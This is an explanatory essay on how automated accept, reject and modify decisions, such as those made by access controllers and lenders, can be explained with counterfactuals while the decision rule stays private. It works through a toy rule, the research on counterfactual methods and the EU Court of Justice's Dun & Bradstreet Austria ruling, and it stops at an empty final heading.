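# Explaining accept, reject and modify decisions without revealing the decision rule

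## The decision, the rule and the people involved

Software now decides many requests that clerks or administrators once handled, such as requests for a loan, a file or a set of medical records. The program may grant the request, refuse it or grant something else instead. The person affected may want an explanation, and in some cases the law entitles them to one. The program's owner often wants to keep the decision rule private. This rule is whatever maps a request to an outcome, and it may be a written policy, a scoring formula or a trained model. One proposal for serving both sides is to give counterfactual explanations, which state a change to the request that would have led to a different outcome. How well they serve both sides depends on who is asking, whose data are at stake and what the owner wants to hide.

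### Attributes, rules and the decision point

In computer security, access control determines who may do what with a protected resource. A simple system keeps a list, for each file, of the people who may open it. A richer one assigns people to roles, such as manager or analyst, and attaches permissions to the roles. Both become clumsy when permission depends on several facts at once, such as a person's location and whether they have had recent privacy training, because administrators then have to create a new role for every combination.

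Attribute-based access control bases decisions on characteristics instead. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) sets out the standard definition for US federal agencies. An attribute is a name with a value, such as department = cardiology. Some attributes describe the requester, some the object requested, and some the current conditions, such as the time of day or threat level. The system compares them with a policy, a set of rules over attributes, and grants or denies the operation. In the guide's example, every nurse practitioner in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. The hospital doesn't have to name the nurses in the policy, so a new nurse gets access once the hospital has recorded the right attributes and loses it if those attributes change.

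Hu and colleagues call the requester the "subject", but in data protection law the data subject is the person the data are about. In the cardiology example, the nurse is the requester and the patient is the data subject.

Chowdary and Sural (2026), in *EXTree*, write each rule as four parts: conditions on the requester, conditions on the object, conditions on the environment, and the operation that the rule permits. Their toy policy has three rules, which give access to an administrator, an intern with medium clearance, and a manager in human resources with low clearance. Suppose a manager in human resources with medium clearance requests access. The administrator and intern rules fail on role, and the manager rule fails on clearance. Since the policy contains only permissions, the system refuses any request that matches no rule. The policy is odd because the manager is refused for having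 more clearance, and the manager would never guess that reason from a bare refusal.

The policy decision point evaluates the rules, and a separate component, the policy enforcement point, controls access to the resource based on the decision. *Authorization API 1.0*, by Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, specifies the messages between the two so that neither depends on the inner workings of the other. The decision is a single true-or-false value, to which the decision point may attach reasons. In one example, a refusal comes with two reasons. Administrators receive the identifier of the policy that the request failed, while the user is told only that they have insufficient privileges and can contact an administrator.

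### Accept, reject, modify

Hu and colleagues provide for two outcomes, grant and deny, but many practical decisions have a third, modify. Accepting a request means granting it as made, and rejecting it means granting nothing. Modifying it means granting something other than what the requester asked for, called a modified offer.

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses an applicant a loan because their income is £30,000, but would have approved it at £45,000. Refusing this applicant is a rejection, and approving an otherwise identical applicant who earns £45,000 is an acceptance. If the lender instead offered the applicant on £30,000 a smaller loan, that would be a modified offer, which US credit law calls a counteroffer.

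*Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) describes a data access controller that uses a language model to read written policies and then approves a request, denies it or approves it with conditions. Among the test cases, it approved an analytics request for public product metrics without conditions. It denied the marketing department access to a salary table because marketing had no need to know the contents. It approved a request for patient data to make an urgent fix, but required a time limit, logging and a further approval.

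In the patient-data case, the requester still gets the data, on narrower terms, but a modification can also change the data themselves. Under the EU's European Health Data Space Regulation, a researcher or company can apply to a public body for access to health records, and the body issues or refuses a permit. If the application does not meet the requirements for a permit but does meet those for a statistical answer, the body may provide anonymised statistics instead, with the applicant's agreement. These provisions on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, according to *Health data holders and the European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation* (2025), a flyer from SPMS, the Portuguese health ministry's shared-services body.

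A requester learns more from a modified offer than from a rejection, because the offer shows both that the original request fails under the rule and that one particular alternative passes.

### Who asks, who is judged and who guards

In lending, the applicant is the requester, the data subject and the person judged. The lender owns the decision rule and is the controller, the term in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for the body that decides why and how to process personal data. If the lender owes anyone an explanation, it owes it to the applicant, who is also the person it most immediately wants to hide the rule from. The lender also wants to hide the rule from competitors and future applicants, who could learn whatever it tells one applicant.

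The situation is different when a third party asks for someone's data and an automated system guards the data on that person's behalf. *X-NegoBox* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for households that produce and trade electricity. Detailed meter readings can show when people are at home and which appliances they run, so the readings stay in a "Private DataBox" under the household's control. A neighbour, a forecasting service or a market operator can send a request to use them. If the system approves a request, it runs the requester's code locally and releases only the output, with random noise added. This method is called differential privacy, and a number ε limits how much each release can reveal. Each household has a total budget of ε, and every approval uses some of it. Under the decision rule, the outcome depends on the sensitivity of the data, the requester's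 track record, the declared purpose and the remaining budget.

In their worked case, one household asks another for a day of flexibility data at five-minute intervals. With 5.0 of budget left, the box approves the request and allocates 2.25. With 1.5 left, it approves the request, allocates 1.50 and adds a warning about draining the budget. With 0.3 left, it refuses and suggests a coarser, shorter or less sensitive request. The request is the same each time, so the outcome depends on the second household's remaining budget, which the requester cannot see.

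It is unclear how often such a box would make counter-offers. In a simulation of 100 households and 2,500 requests, it accepted 87.49% of the requests, rejected the rest and made no counter-offers. It did make counter-offers in a separate experiment, but only when the starting budget was small. Sengupta and colleagues ran no study with users, so there is no evidence yet on whether the explanations help anyone.

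Both the requester and the data subject have a claim to an explanation. The requester wants to know why the request failed and what to ask for instead, and the data subject wants to know what the guard is disclosing on their behalf. The guard has reason to hide the rule from the requester, but little reason to hide it from the data subject, whose interests it serves. An explanation to the requester can itself reveal information about the data subject. In X-NegoBox, the explanation of a rejection draws on the remaining budget, which hints at how much the household has already disclosed to others. The design also includes a combined privacy and utility score in its explanations "to inform both parties", which is in tension with its guarantee that intermediate results of the negotiation never leave the box.

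Other guards follow the same pattern. Freiberger (2026), in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, proposes an agent that settles routine consent requests from a profile of the user's preferences and passes doubtful ones to the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) covers assistants that store their users' data and assumes that outside tools requesting it may be malicious. An attacker could use a helpful explanation of a refusal to gain access. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, ask researchers to name the caller, the data subject and the adversary separately, because these may be the same person or three different people.

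Protecting other people's data is not in itself a reason to keep a decision rule secret. The health data regulation lists its criteria for a permit in the law itself. The access body must give the applicant its reasons for a refusal, and must publish the refusal and those reasons within 30 working days. Patients get public information about who received access to which datasets and for what purpose, though the listed duties do not include an individual account of each decision.

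### Reasons for keeping a rule private

Wachter and colleagues list three interests that data controllers have in not disclosing their algorithms: protecting trade secrets, protecting the rights of other people (including privacy), and preventing gaming. In access control, security is a fourth interest.

The most obvious reason to keep a decision rule hidden is that it is a trade secret. A lender that has spent years on a scoring model does not want a competitor to rebuild it by submitting some loan applications. The lender needs to protect the rule as a whole, but it can reveal a good deal about any one decision.

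Gaming means changing what the rule measures without changing what its owner cares about. X-NegoBox scores declared purposes from a fixed table in which billing gets 1.0 and behavioural profiling 0.1. A requester who has seen the table knows which purpose to declare, although Sengupta and colleagues present the fixed table as a protection against strategic rewording of purposes. X-NegoBox must then rely on its other check, which compares actual use with the declared purpose and feeds into the requester's trust score. However, an applicant who learns that income matters and goes on to earn more has not gamed the rule. Gaming is therefore a good reason to hide only the attributes that are easy to fake.

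An access policy specifies who can reach which resources, so an attacker who learns that interns with medium clearance are let in knows whose passwords to steal. Chowdary and Sural therefore want the feedback after a refusal to avoid revealing sensitive details of the policy.

The last reason concerns people who are not party to the decision. A model trained on past customers' records can retain information from them, and some attacks use explanations to recover it. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish the confidentiality of the model from the privacy of its training data. The distinction matters because a lender can choose to reveal its own trade secret but cannot waive its customers' privacy for them.

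### What "auditable" means

A decision is auditable if someone other than the decision-maker can establish whether the decision-maker applied the stated rule, and whether it did so lawfully. These are separate questions, because a lender might follow its stated rule exactly when that rule discriminates unlawfully, or might state a lawful rule and secretly use another.

A log may not show which rule was actually used, although designers often treat one as enough. The controller that Al Mandalawi and colleagues built keeps a thorough log, recording the requester, dataset, purpose, policies cited, outcome, any conditions, timestamps and model settings for every decision. But the decision-maker's own system writes the log, so if the rule in use differed from the rule on paper, the log could cite the paper rule every time. An auditor with no independent way to connect outcomes to the rule might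 not notice. The definition also leaves open who the "someone" is. A regulator with confidential access to the rule is in a far better position than an applicant who has only a refusal letter.

### A small rule and the argument to be tested

A toy rule illustrates most of these issues. A request has two scores from 0 to 10: *a* for the safeguards the requester offers and *b* for the sensitivity of the data requested. In a credit application, *a* would represent income and *b* the amount requested. The system accepts the request if 2*a* − *b* ≥ 10. Otherwise, it calculates the largest *b* that would pass, which is 2*a* − 10, and offers to modify the request to that value if it is at least 2. If the value is below 2, the system rejects the request.

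| Request (*a*, *b*) | 2*a* − *b* | Largest *b* that passes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 6) | 12 | 8 | accept |
| (7, 8) | 6 | 4 | modify: offer 4 |
| (5, 6) | 4 | 0 | reject |

The requester sees *a*, *b* and the outcome. The owner keeps back the formula, the threshold of 10 and the minimum offer of 2.

Wachter and colleagues proposed that a counterfactual explanation could help a person understand a decision, contest it and do better next time, all without opening the "black box". A more ambitious version of the case adds justification and audit, and concludes that an owner can explain each decision, keep the rule private and still answer for its use. Call a counterfactual true if the same rule really would have given the stated outcome for the changed request. The ambitious version then needs four premises:

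1. A true counterfactual informs the person about the decision.
2. It justifies the decision.
3. It does not disclose the rule.
4. Someone other than the decision-maker can check it.

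## Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Whether a true counterfactual informs someone depends on what they wanted to know, and people who ask "why?" usually leave part of the question unsaid. A researcher who is refused a set of patient records may have expected the full records or only an anonymised extract. Explaining why the full records were withheld may not explain why no extract was provided.

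### Fact and foil

An explanation is contrastive if it answers the question "why this outcome rather than that one?" The outcome that happened is called the fact, and the one that did not is called the foil. As the psychologist Denis Hilton put it, "Every why question thus has an implicit rather than built into it". Merhout and Inclezan (2026) base software on this idea in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*.

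Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses a famine in India to show why the foil matters. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than last year, but it does not explain why India has one when another country with the same drought does not. The Indian government's failure to store food might explain that. Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation must cite a difference, usually a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If Smith and Jones both had syphilis and only Smith developed paresis, the syphilis caused Smith's paresis but does not explain why Smith has it rather than Jones. Similarly, a short credit history does not explain why a lender refused one applicant and accepted another if both had short histories.

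Tim Miller brought this work to computer science in a 2017 survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which distinguishes foils from counterfactuals. A foil is an outcome that did not happen, while a counterfactual concerns a cause that did not happen. If a lender tells an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan, the loan is the foil and the £45,000 income is the counterfactual. The survey also shows that an explanation can fail when the explainer guesses the wrong foil. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but a bad answer to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either.

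Sometimes the comparison is with something that did happen. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, distinguishes "why was it P rather than Q?" from "why was it P this time but Q that time?" The second kind of question can arise with the household data box described earlier, and the true answer is that the household spent its privacy budget between the two requests. Comparing two people is harder, because an answer to "why me and not my colleague?" has to include information about the colleague.

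### Three outcomes give three questions

When a system can only grant or refuse a request, the foil is easy to guess. When it can also modify the request, there are three questions to distinguish. In the toy rule, *a* stands for safeguards and *b* for sensitivity. The system accepts a request if 2*a* − *b* ≥ 10. Otherwise, it offers 2*a* − 10 if that is at least 2.

The system rejected the request (5, 6) rather than accepting it because its score, 2*a* − *b*, is 4, which is 6 below the threshold for acceptance. If *a* were raised to 8, the system would accept the request without modifying it.

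The system rejected the request rather than modifying it because *a* was too low. Raising *a* to 6 is enough to get a modified offer of 2. No change to *b* would produce an offer, because the size of the offer depends only on *a*. The sensitivity of the data therefore helps to explain why the requester did not get what they asked for, but not why they got no offer. Lipton makes the same point about the drought.

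The remaining question is why the request (7, 8) gets a modified offer of 4 rather than acceptance. It would have been accepted if *a* had been raised to 9, or if the requester had asked for 4. The offer already supplies the second counterfactual.

Most of the technical literature assumes two outcomes. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, define the standard problem as finding the nearest input whose outcome differs from the actual one. When there are only two outcomes, a different outcome is a better one for anyone the system has refused. If modification is a third outcome, the same search from the rejected input (5, 6) stops at (6, 6), 1 unit away, because a modified offer also differs from a rejection. The resulting statement is true, but a requester who wanted 6 and acts on it will get 2.

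*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes the same problem in lending. A borrower who wants a loan only at a low interest rate learns that a higher income would get her "a loan", but not that it would be a high-interest loan. Getting a low-interest loan may require quite different changes. Someone has to choose the target rate for the explanation, and a lender could choose the one that earns it the most.

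Another way to answer a contrastive question is to keep the inputs fixed and force the foil. Merhout and Inclezan do this for a program that schedules nurses under twenty written policies, each with a penalty for breaking it. When a user asks why the program assigned a shift, it works out what would have happened otherwise and reports the undesirable result, such as an understaffed ward. An access system could likewise answer "because accepting would have broken this policy". This answer is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a reason, but it names the policy, which the owner wanted to avoid.

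### The 2017 proposal

Wachter and colleagues base their three aims (understanding a decision, contesting it and doing better next time) on why a data subject might want an explanation. They think controllers should give counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human took part.

Their definition has a fixed form: the decision-maker returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had had other stated values, with everything else the same, the score would have been *p*′. This describes how the outcome depends on facts about the person but not how the model works inside, so the black box stays shut. Even the small neural network in their first experiment, which predicts law students' grades from three inputs, has 941 weights. Listing them would help nobody, whereas a counterfactual for one of these students fits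 in a sentence.

The box stays shut only for the recipient, though. The owner still has to search for the counterfactual, and Wachter and colleagues do this by turning ordinary training around. Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs fit the data. Here the weights stay fixed, and the search adjusts the input until the output reaches a target:

min over *x*′, max over *λ*: *λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

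In this expression, *x* is the actual request, *x*′ is the altered one, *f* is the model's score and *y*′ is the target score. The squared term measures how far the altered request's score is from the target, and the distance *d* measures how much the request has changed. The weight *λ* sets how much a miss counts compared with a change. Maximising over *λ* would make the penalty for any miss infinite, so *f*(*x*′) would have to equal *y*′. In practice, they solve for *x*′, raise *λ* and solve again until the score is close enough to *y*′.

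The toy rule shows why raising *λ* matters. Let *f* be 2*a* − *b*, let the target be 10 and let *d* be squared Euclidean distance. Starting from (5, 6) with *λ* = 1, the best compromise is (7, 5), which scores 9. The system would offer 4 instead of accepting that request, so a letter promising acceptance at (7, 5) would be false. With *λ* = 10, the search reaches roughly (7.35, 4.82), which scores 9.88 and still just fails. As *λ* grows, the answer approaches (7.4, 4.8), the nearest accepted point by Euclidean distance. An owner who uses this method therefore needs to run each candidate through the actual rule before sending it.

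### How the choice of distance changes the answer

Finding the "nearest" counterfactual requires a way to compare changes in different features, such as a point of safeguards with a point of sensitivity, or a year of employment with £1,000 of income. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of each change by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of past cases from the feature's median, and then adding up the results. A change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up the changes without squaring them tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes explanations shorter.

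Applied to (5, 6) with acceptance as the foil, three reasonable distances give three answers.

| Distance | Nearest accepted request | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (7.4, 4.8) | both scores |
| Sum of the changes | (8, 6) | *a* only |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by its median absolute deviation (1 for *a*, 3 for *b*) | (5, 0) | *b* only |

All of these are true, but the last is of little use to the requester because it amounts to saying that they could have had data with no sensitivity.

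The law-school experiment shows the same thing with a trained model. One student has a college grade average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39. Wachter and colleagues ask what would lower this student's predicted result from slightly above average to average. With unscaled Euclidean distance, the answer is a grade average of 1.5 and almost no change in the exam score. With their preferred distance, the grade average stays the same and the exam score falls to 34. For another student, unscaled distance gives an impossible grade average of −1.6.

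Scaling by past data removes absurdities of that kind, but the scale still doesn't reflect how hard a change is for the person to make. As Barocas and colleagues point out, a year in a job might be equated with $5,000 of income when scaled by one lender's data and with $10,000 when scaled by a competitor's. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different advice even if their decision rules were the same. An applicant who could get a better-paid job next week and one who is ill and can only wait would each need yet another scale.

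The owner must also decide which features may change. If the requester cannot improve the safeguards, (8, 6) and (7.4, 4.8) are ruled out, only (5, 0) remains, and the requester cannot get a modified offer. If the project needs exactly this dataset, *b* cannot change and (8, 6) is the answer.

Counterfactual explanations also differ in how much they hold fixed. An *a* of 8 secures acceptance only if *b* stays at 6, whereas an *a* of 10 secures it for any *b* on the scale. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish these as weak and strong validity. They prove that no method can do all three of the following: always return an answer, build it entirely from values that the original input did not have, and guarantee a changed outcome whatever the other features are. They also find that nearly all existing methods produce the same type of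 counterfactual, one of five that their axioms allow, and that this type offers only the weaker guarantee.

So the owner makes several choices before writing an explanation, and different choices would have produced a different true explanation. Counterfactuals can still be informative, but a decision rarely has only one, and an owner with something to hide can choose among them.

### Attributions, reasons, recourse and causes

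Several other things go by the name of explanation, and it is easy to mistake a counterfactual for one of them.

Feature attributions give each feature a share of the score. SHAP, a popular method, takes the gap between this case's score and the average score and divides it among the features, using a scheme from cooperative game theory. Suppose that past requests average 5 on *a* and 3 on *b*, and that the two vary independently. The average score is then 7, and (5, 6) falls 3 below it. Since its *a* is average, SHAP attributes the whole shortfall to *b* and gives *a* a weight of zero. A requester who read the weights as advice would work on *b*, which would have had to fall to 0 to secure acceptance, when raising *a* by 3 would have been enough. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues from synthetic examples that such weights cannot show how features affect a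 decision, even when computed for the decision itself instead of the score.

A list of reasons, like those US creditors send after a refusal, names what counted most against the applicant and need not give the size or even the direction of any change. Suppose an applicant misses the pass mark by 5 points, having lost 60 for a past bankruptcy and 5 for a slightly low income. The obvious counterfactual is a small rise in income, while the obvious reason to list is the bankruptcy. Both are accurate, but an applicant told only about the income will badly misunderstand how the lender judged them. Barocas and colleagues worry most about the case where the heavy factor is something like race, because a counterfactual chosen for the easiest change could hide it and leave people believing that they could have changed the outcome.

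Recourse is advice on what to do. Karimi and colleagues trace the usual formula to Ustun and colleagues, who replaced distance with the cost of an action and restricted the search to actions that the person can take. The law-school model shows that a counterfactual can be useful as an explanation but not as recourse. For one Black student, the counterfactual for an average predicted grade is an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28 and a change of race to white. The student can't act on this, so a recourse method would exclude it from the start. But it gives the student strong grounds for contesting the prediction, because it reveals that the model's treatment of them depends on race. Wachter and colleagues add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part.

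Causal counterfactuals, unlike ordinary ones, account for how changing one thing changes others. Karimi and colleagues imagine a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. An ordinary counterfactual holds savings fixed, so the applicant would need a $25,000 raise, to $100,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise, to $85,000, also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough for approval.

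The error can also go the other way, so that following the advice does not lead to acceptance. Suppose that strengthening the safeguards in the toy example means keeping detailed logs of who opened which record, and that these logs make the dataset more sensitive, so each point added to *a* also adds half a point to *b*. A requester at (5, 6) who raises *a* to 8 then ends up at (8, 7.5), scores 8.5 and gets an offer of 6. The statement "with *a* at 8 and everything else the same, the system would have accepted" is still true, but the requester could not have raised *a* while keeping everything else the same.

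Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out causal models. An accurate one is hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson, and using one would be a mistake for one of their aims, helping people spot errors in their data. If a lender's file lists the wrong income for an applicant, correcting the entry changes nothing else. A counterfactual that holds everything else fixed is therefore right for spotting such an error, but it misleads people who use it to plan.

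### How current methods choose

Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, so researchers have added requirements for choosing among them. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) lists the common ones, including proximity, sparsity (changing few features), actionability and plausibility. It finds no clear guidance on how to measure success beyond checking that the outcome changes.

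A counterfactual is plausible if the altered case looks like one that could occur. Plausibility matters because searching for a small change is mathematically the same as searching for an adversarial example, an input altered imperceptibly to fool a classifier. An applicant aged 19 with 15 years in the same job may be very close to the decision boundary but help no one as a counterfactual. Few methods put plausibility first, according to *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025). The same paper describes DiCE, a widely used method that returns a set of counterfactuals and favours sets that are diverse, sparse and close to the original case. Diversity lets people choose a route based on their own circumstances, but it also reveals several points on the decision boundary instead of one.

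These requirements conflict. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, ran 14 methods on 18 datasets under the same conditions and found that none was best overall. Among the methods that explain individual cases, DiCE changed the fewest features. CADEX found the closest counterfactuals, but they were less realistic. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which model the data distribution, almost always achieved the target outcome with plausible cases, but these were somewhat farther from the original case. *PAR* (2026) reports the same tension between plausibility and closeness, and adds that a rival method's close counterfactuals often failed once the classifier changed.

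That last problem matters to anyone who acts on an explanation, because lenders retrain their models while applicants are saving. The nearest accepted point lies on the boundary, so a small shift in the boundary can mean that the point is no longer accepted. If the owner of the toy rule raises the threshold from 10 to 10.5, a requester who has worked up to (8, 6) gets an offer of 5.5 instead of acceptance. If the explanation had given 9 as the target for *a*, a requester who reached it would still be accepted, but would have done more than the old rule required.

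Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often this happens. They generated counterfactuals with six methods designed to withstand model changes and two that were not, then tested each counterfactual against networks altered in eight ways, from small changes to the weights to a new architecture. On a breast cancer dataset, counterfactuals from the 2017 method remained valid 96% of the time when the weights moved slightly. When the researchers retrained the same network on the same data from a different random start, only 50% remained valid, although such retraining changed fewer than 5% of the networks' predictions on average.

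Robust methods did better, although a guarantee against one kind of change gave little protection against another. One method, APΔS, survived 94% of small weight changes on that dataset but only 11% of retrainings from a new start. The most consistent method, RobX, never fell below 99.4%. It moves each counterfactual towards a past case that sits safely inside the accepted region, and its stricter version required the largest changes of any method on every dataset. The method that required the smallest changes was not the most robust on any of the four datasets. An owner can avoid this trade-off by honouring the counterfactuals it has already given. Barocas and colleagues report an argument by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the stated change gets the loan even if the model has since changed.

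A promise to honour a counterfactual covers only the stated point, and applicants rarely land on it exactly. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, consider a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. She will naturally assume that $16,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and has finished saving. The counterfactual guarantees neither, and if the model is complicated enough, either assumption could be false without her being able to tell.

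Their remedy is to add the missing information. In their example, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejects an applicant who has no savings, and the counterfactual is to save 100 marks. The accompanying card adds that any larger amount would also work, that the advice no longer applies if the applicant opens a checking account, that housing makes no difference, and that a change of job might. It also states that the same advice applies to people under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks saved. The card is far more informative than the counterfactual alone because it discloses several of the tree's branches.

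## What EU data protection law requires a controller to explain

The law limits which true counterfactuals an owner can choose. In the EU, the main limit comes from the GDPR, which lets people demand information about some automated decisions that use their personal data. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this information had to include an explanation, until the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it must.

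### The articles and the dispute over them

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A controller may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires safeguards that at least let the person have a human step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

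The general right of access in Article 15 lets anyone ask a controller for a copy of the data it holds about them. Under point (1)(h), the controller must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least those that fall under Article 22, along with their significance and likely consequences for the person. According to recital 63, access should not harm the rights of others, including trade secrets, but this is no reason to refuse the person all information.

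Recital 71 includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards, but neither article contains the word "explanation". Courts use recitals, which are part of a law's preamble, to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a right by itself. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) traces the academic dispute to the word's placement in a recital rather than an article.

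Wachter and Mittelstadt, who proposed counterfactual explanations with Russell in 2017, also wrote a paper that year with Luciano Floridi arguing that the GDPR contains no binding right to have a particular decision explained. One of their reasons was that Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase, "the logic involved", for the notices that controllers give when they obtain someone's data. There may be no decision to explain at that point, so the phrase would have to mean a general description of the system. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information about the logic is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights. State and colleagues similarly argue that people can hardly contest a decision they don't understand. France and Hungary have written an explicit right to an explanation into national law.

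It was also unclear who had to explain a decision. A lender often buys a score from a credit agency and refuses the applicant because of it. The lender may not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency can argue that it made no decision. The EU's highest court closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

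### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The Austrian case (C-203/22) also began with a score. A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman, CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to give her more information than it already had.

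D&B had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". The score suggested that she had very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford even €10 a month.

In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B because the company had neither enabled CK to understand how it arrived at her score nor properly explained why it could not. The ruling became final, and D&B disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that D&B had done enough. CK challenged this in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B would have to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

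- the personal data that D&B had used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
- a list of the scores that D&B had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the rest

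CK could have used the first four items to recalculate her score. The last would have helped her check whether D&B had used the formula it showed her, which was reasonable to want after the misleading score. But disclosing everything on the list would also have revealed the decision rule and other people's data. The Vienna court therefore asked how much of this the GDPR requires.

### What the Court of Justice decided

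The Court of Justice did not adopt the list. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism worked and the result it produced in their case. The right is mainly meant to let them contest the decision. The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach the result, so that they can understand which of their data it used. The controller has this duty even if its system is complicated.

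Sending someone only a complex formula doesn't meet the standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This part of the judgment helps owners who want to keep a formula private. On this point, the Court of Justice relied on guidelines that the EU's national data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a controller should find simple ways to convey its rationale or criteria and need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm.

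According to State and colleagues, the same guidelines recommend telling people, among other things, which categories of data are used, why they are relevant, how the controller builds any profile and how it uses that profile to reach the decision. A lender that relies on a credit score should be able to explain the score and its rationale to the applicant.

On CK's misleading score, the Court of Justice reasoned that if D&B had given the operator a different profile from the one it showed her, she could demand the real one as part of her own data. D&B would also have to explain why the two differed, because that concerns the logic involved.

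A clear explanation is therefore still inadequate if it describes a rule that the controller did not use. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself, but the answer contains no such requirement. The opening words of Article 15(1) let her check that D&B's data about her are correct, but it is much harder for her to establish whether D&B combined those data in the way it describes.

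Under the judgment, a controller that thinks the information it owes contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must hand that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the data subject may see. Austria had a provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a member state can't fix in advance the result of a balancing that must be done case by case.

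So EU law may let an owner keep the rule from the applicant, but not from the authorities. Supervisory authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, though their staff are bound by professional secrecy. The duty to hand over the information arises when the controller itself objects to disclosing it. In practice, a controller that sends a counterfactual and never mentions a secret may therefore avoid scrutiny unless the person complains or the authority decides to investigate.

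### How far the judgment supports counterfactuals

The Court of Justice wrote that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to the 2017 proposal for counterfactual explanations. It is the judgment's only concrete example of an explanation that might be enough, so a controller that relies on it has a reasonable argument.

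The sentence carries limited weight, though. It leaves the finding to a national court, allows for other ways to explain, and concerns only one kind of profiling. It doesn't reappear in the formal ruling, where the only standard is the procedure and principles actually applied. It also concerns transparency and intelligibility, and an intelligible statement can still omit something the controller must provide.

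A single counterfactual includes only the data that would have to change. The applicant described earlier, whose counterfactual was a small rise in income, would not learn from it that the lender had also used their bankruptcy. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement that people understand which of their data the controller used.

In the credit version of the toy rule, an applicant rejected at (5, 6) could receive the true counterfactual that an income score of 8 would have secured the loan. A controller that had to explain the procedure and principles would have to reveal more. It might state that it weighs income against the amount requested, gives income more weight, and offers a smaller loan to applicants who can't have the full amount but whose income would support a loan of a certain size. The applicant would then know the general shape of the rule, but none of its numbers. An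 owner who considers even the shape a secret would have to make that case to the authority or court.

The wording about how far a variation would have changed the result may also require more than one altered case. A strict reading would require the lender to convey how strongly the outcome depends on each item, which is closer to the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose than to a bare counterfactual. On a lenient reading, one variation is enough, and nothing in the judgment prevents the controller from choosing whichever suits it. The strict reading better fits the purpose of the right, since a person who wants to contest a decision needs to know what it depended on.

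Even so, one true counterfactual would have helped CK more than what she received. If, for example, D&B had told her that she would have passed with a different address, she would have known that the refusal was not based on the favourable score, and she would have had something specific to contest.

### What legal experts found missing

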